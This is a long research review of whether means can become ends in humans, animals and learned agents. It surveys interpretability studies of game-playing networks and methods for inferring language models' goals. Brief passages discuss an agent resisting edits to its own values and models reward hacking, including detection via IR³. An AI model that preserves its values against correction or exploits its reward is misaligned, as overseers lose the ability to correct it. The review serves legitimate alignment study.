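Yudkowsky argues in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that a means can't become an end in an ideal decision system. In his sketch, outcomes have utilities, and the system calculates the expected utilities of actions from those utilities and its beliefs. Utilities and expected utilities are both numbers, but he compares them to two data types in a programming language that can't convert one into the other. If an earthquake destroys all the chocolate at the supermarket, someone about to drive there for chocolate puts the car keys away, because the drive had no value of its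 own.

On this view, instrumental value is a shortcut. If being in the car usually leads to something good, a planner can aim to get into the car without working out all the consequences every time. It should drop the shortcut when it fails, for example if getting in would mean ripping off the car door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky concedes that human brains don't separate instrumental and terminal values so clearly. Wanting to ban guns and wanting to save lives feel much the same, and people probably don't remember how they acquired all their values.

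A learned value function has the same weakness, since it stores the number without the reason for it.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Psychologists study whether a means can become an end with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with a chemical that makes the rat ill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't discover during the test that the lever leads to food it dislikes. If it presses less than before, it must be combining what it already knew about the lever bringing this food with what it already knew about the food being bad.

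The outcome depends on the length of training. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), animals cut back after short training but carry on after long training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the difference by proposing that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One, associated with the prefrontal cortex, plans by working out values from a model of what leads to what. The other, associated with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, looks up stored values. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but looking up a value takes much less computation. In this account, the brain uses whichever system should be more accurate, so it relies on stored values once long training has made them reliable.

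Experiments on brain damage fit this account. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum keep adjusting to devaluation no matter how long they train. Even briefly trained rats keep pressing after devaluation if they have damage to prefrontal areas.

The corridor shows why a stored value can persist after the reward behind it is gone. Suppose someone removes the reward at Goal and places the traveller there, so that it learns of the change. If the traveller relies on stored values, Goal drops to 0 but Key stays at 0.9. With α = 1, Key drops to 0 on the next walk from Start, and Start drops to 0 on the walk after that. A planner would set all three to 0 at once.

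### A test for means and ends

A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be acting on an out-of-date value estimate, rather than valuing pressing for its own sake. To allow for slow learners, we can call a value instrumental to the extent that it falls once the reward it predicted is gone and the agent has had the chance to learn this. The table applies this criterion to the value of Key after Goal loses its reward.

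| Agent | Before | Immediately after | After learning | Instrumental share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller that plans | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Traveller with stored values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, but with a reward of 0.1 for the key | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Collector, which likes keys for themselves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

Someone who tested too early would confuse the second agent with the fourth. How long to wait depends on the animal and the task. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food and then let some of them eat until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when pressing delivered no food, but they stopped after a few trials when it did. They apparently had to taste the food while full to learn that it was worth less to them.

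Other changes in value don't require such learning. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes rats that had never lacked salt. They learned that a stick popping out of the wall signaled a spray of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided the stick. Experimenters then injected them with chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation, and almost immediately the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it. The post suggests that innate circuits respond directly to a prediction of salt, but that such predictions fade when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. Balleine's results support this. Rats trained while hungry and tested when full still pressed the lever, but they seldom opened the flap to the food.

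The tester also has to remove every reward that the key helps the learner reach. If the key opened a second door that led to another reward, it would keep some of its value after Goal lost its reward, even though it would still be only a means.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

People sometimes keep heading for a place after it has stopped leading anywhere good. They may have become attached to the place itself, or their knowledge of where it leads may be out of date. Learners that use the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state, make this mistake because their knowledge is out of date.

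Suppose a learner has learned the whole corridor. Then either Goal loses its reward or Key starts leading straight to End, and the learner practises only from Key onwards. Either change makes Start worthless, but some learners will keep their old value for Start.

| What the learner stores | Start's value after the reward changes | Start's value after the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.81 | 0.81 |
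| Expected visits, and rewards | 0 | 0.81 |
| Connections between states, and rewards | 0 | 0 |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the last pictures swapped between the two, and choose between the two opening pictures. In two studies, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, which matches the prediction in the middle row (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*).

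Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, found the same difference in a more lifelike task. In one part of the study, 130 light drinkers searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They learned the best of four paths, practised only the later stages after a change there, and then started again from the beginning. The odds of switching paths were about 1,190 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in connections. After a change in connections, participants did not switch detectably more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same.

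People adapted well when a large reward appeared in a place they had rarely visited, which doesn't fit a successor representation learned from their own choices, because it would hardly have included that place. Musial and colleagues think that people may instead forecast where random choices would lead, and partly rely on stored values. They can't rule out that people are ordinary planners who learn about rewards faster than about routes. Under either explanation, failing to switch after a route had changed was a failure of knowledge, and it gives no reason to think that anyone had come to value the old route for its own sake.

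Participants seemed to rely more on stored values when they collected drinks in a virtual bar than when they collected cash. This was equally true of light and heavy drinkers, so the study doesn't support the idea that heavy drinkers generally rely more on habit.

### Why evolution might reward a means

In all these cases the rewards stay fixed while the agent learns. But a designer or evolution can make a means rewarding from the start. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness used to judge the agent, then searched for the reward function that produced the highest fitness.

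In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until reaching it, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. The bird plans with a learned model, but the model uses only what the bird senses now, so it has no record of where the bird has just looked.

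With a reward only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average. It usually got stuck, because its model predicted worms in places where it had eaten before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function the researchers found produced 408.7, and eating played only a small part in it:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after ten steps earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for a worm. Exploring is a means to fitness, but the bird does it for its own sake.

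Potential shaping couldn't have produced this result, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. Given the bird's faulty model, the best policy for a reward based only on eating is the one that gets it stuck.

In another experiment, an agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but it didn't take the time to eat. Rewarding a means helps only in the right amount. Singh and colleagues found that amount by trying 54,000 reward functions and counting the food the agent ate.

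They add that an agent with enough time, a good enough learning method and a stable world could do as well with a reward for fitness alone. Rewarding the means to fitness helps because the agent is limited, for example by a short life or a poor model.

Real animals also explore for the sake of exploring. Monkeys work at mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Singh and colleagues report that the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without further pairing with food, whereas a learned signal for food stops motivating them unless food often follows it. By the criterion above, exploration is an end for the animal, even if it evolved because it led to food and safety.

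### Can an animal acquire new rewards?

Rigoli argues that animals also gain new ends during their lives, through conditioned reinforcement. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with illness before giving the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed the lever, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. On his account, learning first gives the cue a stored value, which then enters the reward function the animal uses to plan.

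A learner with stored values would press the lever even if its reward function had never changed. Pressing leads to the cue, so if the cue has a stored value of 0.9, a temporal-difference update with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 raises the value of pressing to 0.81. Illness lowers the value of the sugar water, but the cue keeps its old value until the rat has seen what now follows it. Rigoli considers the objection that stored values, by definition, don't belong in a reward function. He replies that this is too strict, because anyone who accepts that rewards can be learned has to accept that stored values might become rewards.

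That reply shows that the conversion is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that it happened. If the cue's value is only a forecast, it should fade once the cue has repeatedly led to nothing, whereas a genuine reward should keep its value. Rigoli reports that cues gradually stop motivating animals in these conditions, which suggests that their value was mostly a forecast. However, in ordinary conditioning a response that has faded can return in a different place or after some time, so part of the value may survive. Nobody has yet established whether this also happens when animals work to obtain a cue.

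Rigoli's explanation of why such a mechanism might have evolved is similar to Singh and colleagues' argument. Money leads to good things in so many situations that seeking it for its own sake saves a great deal of planning. He also notes that people tend to acquire their ethical values when young and keep them as adults, which hints that acquired ends may resist change. But this is weak evidence unless the original reward has stopped. For example, an adult who learned generosity through praise may still receive praise for it.

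There may be other ways to acquire an end. Rigoli suggests that people can adopt one by watching someone else pursue it, though he finds no clear support in studies of how goals spread between people. In one study, reading about a person seeking money made participants pursue money more only if they already cared about it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that people set themselves new targets, such as a level of financial security, just as the body has a target for hydration. Reward is then how much closer they get to the target. On this theory, a new end begins as a target and needn't start out as a forecast of anything else.

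### Is the distinction confused?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that the distinction between means and ends misdescribes agents whose values develop as they grow. He compares values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and so many other plant genes depend on them that they are hard to replace and hardly ever change. That doesn't make them evolution's ends, although someone could predict a good deal about plants by treating them as ends and the other genes as means of passing them on. Ngo argues that people likewise begin with a few values and develop strategies for serving them, and that these strategies become values that need strategies of their own. He would rather ask which goals have power over which others, and which are easy to replace.

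The best reply is that wanting something as a means depends on a belief about what it leads to. A person who eats spinach only for health will stop on learning that it isn't healthy, but a person who likes the taste needs no belief about health. How easy a goal is to replace doesn't capture this difference, since a diabetic may have no substitute for insulin yet would happily give it up after a cure. Long use also doesn't always turn a strategy into an end. Many people work at a job for years without coming to love it, and others love an activity the first time they try it.

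Ngo answered a related objection by saying that an agent can't create a new goal without making it an end to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. This describes learners with stored values quite well, at least until those values are updated. It doesn't hold for a planner that recomputes its values each time. Ngo's point counts against classifying every value as purely a means or purely an end, but the criterion allows for degrees.

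*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learner with two parts. One part plans how to satisfy its desires. The other, which the post calls a demon, has no understanding of the world and edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the planner expected. The whole system maximises reward, but the planning part pursues whatever it has learned to desire.

Suppose eating candy gives a reward of 1, and the agent has learned to expect that reward. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the editing stops. If the agent later discovers that a signal in its brain always accompanies the reward, the idea of that signal gains no appeal, because the error is still 0. The agent keeps wanting candy and may never want the reward signal.

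Gwern's argument about AlphaZero suggests the objection that the desire for candy is only a forecast of reward, which the demon would edit away if candy stopped being rewarding. By the criterion, candy would then be instrumental. This describes the whole system fairly, but a planner that knows about the demon can interfere. In the post's example, a person may not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if their brain gradually made them stop loving their children. An agent that prevents the editing never learns what would lower the value, so its resistance is itself evidence that the value is an end. The traveller would be glad to learn that its key no longer fits, since that would save it a wasted trip, but an agent that wanted to go on loving keys would have a reason to avoid anything that might change its mind.

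Aronowitz argues that a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities, as well as in their rewards and desires. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, rather than, say, whether she wants something spicy, and this choice of question affects what she eats. Nobody could work out such divisions from a person's current rewards, because they come from the person's past, language and surroundings, and redoing them after every change of values would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what the person values, and that Masha is ambivalent about her old way of life.

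One can reply that how a person divides up the options affects which ones they compare, without making any of them more attractive. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. She calls a person ambivalent if he consistently does this, and says he could resolve the conflict either by attending to coatings or by caring less about birds. But if Hamza bought coated windows as soon as someone reminded him, it would be simpler to say that he had overlooked the coating.

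Aronowitz's view is more useful for explaining how a new end might begin. Another of her characters, Zaid, doesn't care about birds, but he often makes plans with a brother who does, and he picks up the habit of sorting options by their effect on birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them. Someone who rejects her view would say that Zaid has learned a useful way to plan with his brother, but that his values haven't changed.

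Choices could help decide such cases. Suppose a friend points out to Masha that the best dish on the menu mixes meat and dairy. If she orders it happily, the old question was only limiting which dishes she considered. If she accepts a worse lunch to keep meat and dairy apart, and isn't doing so to please anyone else, she still values the rule.

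## What has looking inside game-playing networks shown about their goals?

An agent's choices and value output often don't show whether it wants something as a means or as an end. Researchers can also examine a trained network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input, and change them while the network runs.

### Reading concepts with a linear probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small model that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. If z is the list of activations and the concept is, say, one player's lead in material, the probe's prediction is

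w·z + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on positions where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new positions. A weighted sum can't do much calculation, so accurate predictions suggest that the network has already computed most of the answer. As a check, researchers also train a probe on the raw board and compare the two probes' accuracy.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports probes of every block at many points in a million-step training run, using positions from human games. A probe's r² is 1 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it always guesses the average. Many concepts started to become predictable at around 32,000 steps. Once training had reached 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 from about the tenth block onwards for the overall score that the chess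 program Stockfish 8 gives a position.

The layer where probes work best depends on the concept. Probes for a threat of checkmate grew more accurate all the way through the network, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves without search. Probes for threats in general and for the difference in piece counts were most accurate in the early blocks and much less accurate after that. The later blocks may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer.

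In 12 of the probes' most extreme errors, the predicted Stockfish score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such captures because its search will play them out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. These errors therefore probably reflect the network's knowledge about the next move rather than a different preference among positions.

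### Piece values in the value output

The same study also predicted AlphaZero's value output v from human concepts, using

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The vector c lists the concepts, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the piece values taught to beginners after about 128,000 training steps. With six broader concepts, material became important first, at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. The weights show the relative importance of the concepts but not how much of the value output the concepts explain together, and the main text gives no figure for that.

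If the weight for a queen is 0.9, an extra queen in an otherwise level position predicts a value of tanh(0.9), or about 0.72. For AlphaZero, this value reflects only how often an extra queen leads to a win. But a program that was also rewarded for every move it kept its queen would have a positive weight for queens too. Similarly, a probe for "has key" would succeed on both the traveller, which wants the key to open the door, and the collector, which wants keys for their own sake.

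A probe that finds that a value network represents material shows that the network has knowledge of the game, but not whether it values material for its own sake. A better test would give the program many choices between two equally certain wins, one of which gives up the queen. A program whose only goal was winning would have no reason to prefer the win that keeps the queen.

Another weakness of probes, which the AlphaZero researchers acknowledge, is that they detect only correlation. The network may not use the concept at all, or may use something else that usually accompanies it.

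### Short-term and long-term concepts in Hex

Behavioural tests can show whether a network is able to use what a probe finds. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and behavioural tests on an AlphaZero agent for Hex. Hex players take turns filling cells and win by connecting their two sides of the board. The researchers studied nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two possible links between them. If the opponent blocks one link, the player can complete the other.

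Lovering and colleagues called a pattern short-term if completing it would win the game at once, and long-term if the player would still need other connections. Probes detected short-term patterns best in the network's final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that short-term patterns may need more computation because they depend on the whole board, or may sit near the output because they determine the next move directly. The result therefore does not establish that the final layers represent goals and the middle layers represent the means of reaching them.

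In the behavioural tests, the agent had to use a pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. But in 25% of the tests involving cells that could no longer affect the result, it wasted a move on one. The agent was rewarded only for winning, so it had no reason to avoid a wasted move that didn't affect the result, though a human player might see such a move as ignorance. The probes were also less accurate for these cells, so the agent may have been both indifferent and ignorant. Testing it in positions where a wasted move loses the game would help to separate the two explanations.

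Lovering and colleagues did not test whether changing the network's representation of a pattern changes its play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not have. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the activations, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that at every step

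v·z(preferred line) ≥ v·z(rejected line)

To filter the results, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped with new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games explained those concepts no better than human games did.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

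| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 after. The study had no control group, so practice or easier puzzles could have produced some of the gain.

Schut and colleagues assume that all of AlphaZero's plans have the same terminal goal, the best possible result of the game, and their method was not designed to discover that goal. They also assume that the concepts are instrumental goals, such as capturing a piece or gaining space. Some of the play they describe fits this assumption. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop because Black's king will be exposed.

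Researchers also pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the directions for strategic themes that people had already labelled, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. The network evidently uses these directions to choose moves. But the experiment measured only which moves it chose. With a theme such as gaining space, the push might have made the network predict better results from gaining space, or made it choose moves that gain space regardless of the results it predicted.

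### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Other studies have looked for plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with search turned off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

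The researchers' main method, activation patching, uses a position and a copy altered in one detail, such as an extra pawn, so that the best move changes. They run the network on the original position but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's confidence in the right move drops sharply, the replaced activations contained information it needed.

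In layer 10, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

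Jenner and colleagues also found a component that seems to carry information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. The results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The reply lands on the same square when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and such captures were overrepresented in the data.

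Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned habits about which moves are usually good can override the look-ahead. If so, a network can find a winning move and still play another, and the bad move would not show that it had a goal other than winning.

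These experiments locate parts of a plan in the network. They show that the network takes a later rook move into account, but they don't show why it favors the resulting position.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied DRC, a type of network that learns to play without being given a model of the game and processes each position several times before it moves. In the usual version, the agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

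In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which way a box would leave each square. The probes predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the network's activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, the box went that way 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked.

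In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's plans in 400 levels, each with a short and a long solution, to try to make it use the long one. The two solutions differed in the agent's route in 200 levels and in one box's route in the other 200. The researchers compared their edits with edits in random directions.

| Part of the plan edited | Success in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits |
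|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so the edits changed how the agent pursued its goal without changing the goal. In most of the cases Taufeeque and colleagues studied, once they stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it worked out a better one and followed it.

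They also explained a habit that might have looked like a preference. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time for planning.

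The 2024 study found no representation of how good each plan was, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found something like one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They traced the plan to 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations matching the board. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Partial routes grow outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, both of which spread along a route, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation.

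Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to Q-values and describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong. But like a Q-value, the activation on a square combines the agent's goals (targets) with its knowledge of the route to them (obstacles).

The agent also seems to care about the length of a route, since it usually takes the shorter one, but the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer. An observer who treated them as the agent's values would conclude that it is indifferent to length. The shorter route usually wins because it connects box to target sooner and then suppresses its rivals. By exploiting this timing difference, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer of two routes. A preference can therefore come from how a network plans without appearing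 in any value it stores.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that learned to reach cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Three measures of distance predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

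About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 channels were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place there, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored these edits by the agent's average per-step probability of following the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The agent did not always respond to the edit, just as it did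 not always respond to real cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from its usual path to the corner.

The paper describes the channels as representations of a goal, and they do help determine where the agent goes. But Mini and colleagues also write that after such a replacement the network behaves as if the cheese were in the new place. That would make the edit a change of belief, because the agent would still want cheese but be wrong about where it is.

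### What would a separate goal look like?

If a network had a separate goal component, changing it would alter what the agent pursues but not its predictions about the world. The draw score in Leela Chess Zero behaves this way, because a user can change it without affecting the predicted chances of a win, a draw or a loss. But the developers added it by hand, outside the network.

The relevant predictions are about what would follow from a given action, since the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour should change with its goal. Suppose an edit makes the traveller stay at Key. The traveller should no longer expect to reach Goal, but it should still predict that the key would open the door if it walked on. If it now predicts that the door would stay shut, the edit has changed its knowledge. The agent should also pursue its new goal skilfully, for example by getting round unfamiliar walls,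 because an edit that only damaged the network could also change where the agent ends up.

None of the studies described here shows such a component. The maze network comes closest, since the edited agent heads for a new place and can still find its way there. But this network uses the cheese's location only to go to it, so "the cheese is there" and "go there" have the same effect on its behaviour.

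Training a network to use the cheese's location in two ways could show whether an edit changes its belief about where the cheese is or changes what it pursues. Suppose researchers trained it to fetch the cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red, then edited the channels that track the cheese to indicate a different place. If the agent went to that place under the green light and avoided it under the red one, the edit would have changed its belief. If it went there under the green light but still avoided the real cheese under the red one, the edit would have changed what it pursues.

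## Can a language model's goals be read from its value estimates?

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the model will go on to finish it correctly. The dynamics are trivial, since each action just adds a token to the text, so an observer needn't guess what the model believes about them. (That changes once the model uses tools or waits for a person's reply.)

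### Critics, and training without them

The first developers to train language models on human feedback mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic. Suppose the critic gives a half-written proof a 60% chance of success, but only 20% after the next line. PPO can then treat that line as 0.4 worse than expected and make the model less likely to write it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, replaces the critic with the average score of a group of answers to the same question. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as 0.75 better than expected and a wrong one as 0.25 worse. The usual version then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores. The average is a value estimate, but only for one state, the question before the model has written anything. *Value-Gradient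 Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, but GRPO leaves no critic to inspect.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1, and that good results from newer methods have revived interest in critics. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. On maths problems, GRPO had matched or overtaken every version of PPO by 1,024 answers per update. On long tasks in a computer terminal, it needed 2,048 to catch up.

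Even where a critic exists, it is a poor guide to the model's goals, because it predicts the trainers' reward and the finished model chooses its tokens without using the critic. In Wei and colleagues' maths runs, the critic also saw the reference answer and a worked solution, so its predictions reflected information the model didn't have. Inverting the Bellman equation on a perfect critic would recover only the trainers' scoring rule, which gives 0 for every token before the last and either 1 or 0 for the last.

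A critic has more influence on what a model learns to pursue if trainers use its forecast as the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this with a frozen critic on maths problems, using models with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose above that of PPO trained on checked answers when the reward was the raw forecast. When the forecast was rounded to right or wrong, accuracy only matched PPO's, but training was more stable. Using a value as a reward made the agent in the corridor wait at Key forever, but this model can't collect the reward repeatedly because it gets it only once per answer. It could still learn to write answers that the critic overrates.

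### Log-probabilities as a Q-function

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, without a critic or a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model's probabilities serve as a Q-function.

Suppose the model earns a reward r but pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. Write π for the trained model's probabilities, π_ref for the reference model's, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best Q-function satisfies

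Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

The best policy chooses each token with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), which means that

β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Anyone with access to the two models can calculate the left side from their probabilities alone. The right side is the reward plus a shaping term, with V as the potential and γ = 1. Over a whole answer, the shaping terms add up to −V(s₀), where s₀ is the question. Both answers in a pair start from the same question, so −V(s₀) cancels when DPO compares them.

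The log-ratio therefore has the same ambiguity as potential shaping. Suppose a model, like the traveller, gets a reward of 1 for a finished correct answer, and its value is 0.5 after reading the question. If the first token guarantees a correct answer, the value rises to 1, and that token's log-ratio (times β) is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every later token has a log-ratio of 0. A model that, like the clock-watcher, got a reward of 0.5 for writing that first token and nothing for later ones could have exactly the same log-ratios.

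The logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, have the same freedom, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward. This includes a model with random parameters, so the existence of such a reward isn't evidence that the model has a goal.

They tried the log-ratio on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. One post was about a job offer of 38k for an entry-level position. When they changed the summary to say 250k and a management position, both errors stood out in the log-ratio. But this doesn't show that the model penalises false salaries for their own sake. The wrong tokens would also stand out if they made the summary as a whole less likely to win a comparison.

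Searching for more likely summaries amounts to searching for summaries with a higher implicit reward. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the model's win rate in comparisons by 10–15%. With a wider search, the summaries became extremely long and won less often. The implicit reward evidently depended on something besides summary quality.

### From a model's outputs back to its training reward

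*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies similar algebra to models trained only to imitate example answers. It shows that this training is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, so each token's log-probability equals a task reward plus a shaping term. To get a usable reward, it subtracts the log-probability that an earlier checkpoint from the same run assigns to the token. The result can guide further training, but the subtraction doesn't show which part is reward and which is shaping.

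*IR³* (2026) works from the change in a model's outputs during training on human feedback. It assumes that

π_trained(answer) ∝ π_base(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β)

If training made answer A four times as likely and answer B half as likely, then A's reward is higher by β log 8, or about 2.1β. To estimate the reward R, we can train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several base model answers to the same question, and use the network's scores as the reward. These scores can rank answers to one question, but adding 10 to the score of every answer to that question wouldn't affect how well the network does this task, so the scores can't show whether the model prefers one question to another.

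*IR³* is meant to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, and doesn't need to recover the exact training reward. The inferred reward may also include things that no trainer rewarded. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by response length in GRPO made wrong answers grow longer. A network that compares outputs from before and after such training might well infer a reward for length.

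### A test of means and ends

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a larger gap between two utilities meant the model chose the higher one more reliably. The fit was better for more capable models, and the largest models' preferences were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time.

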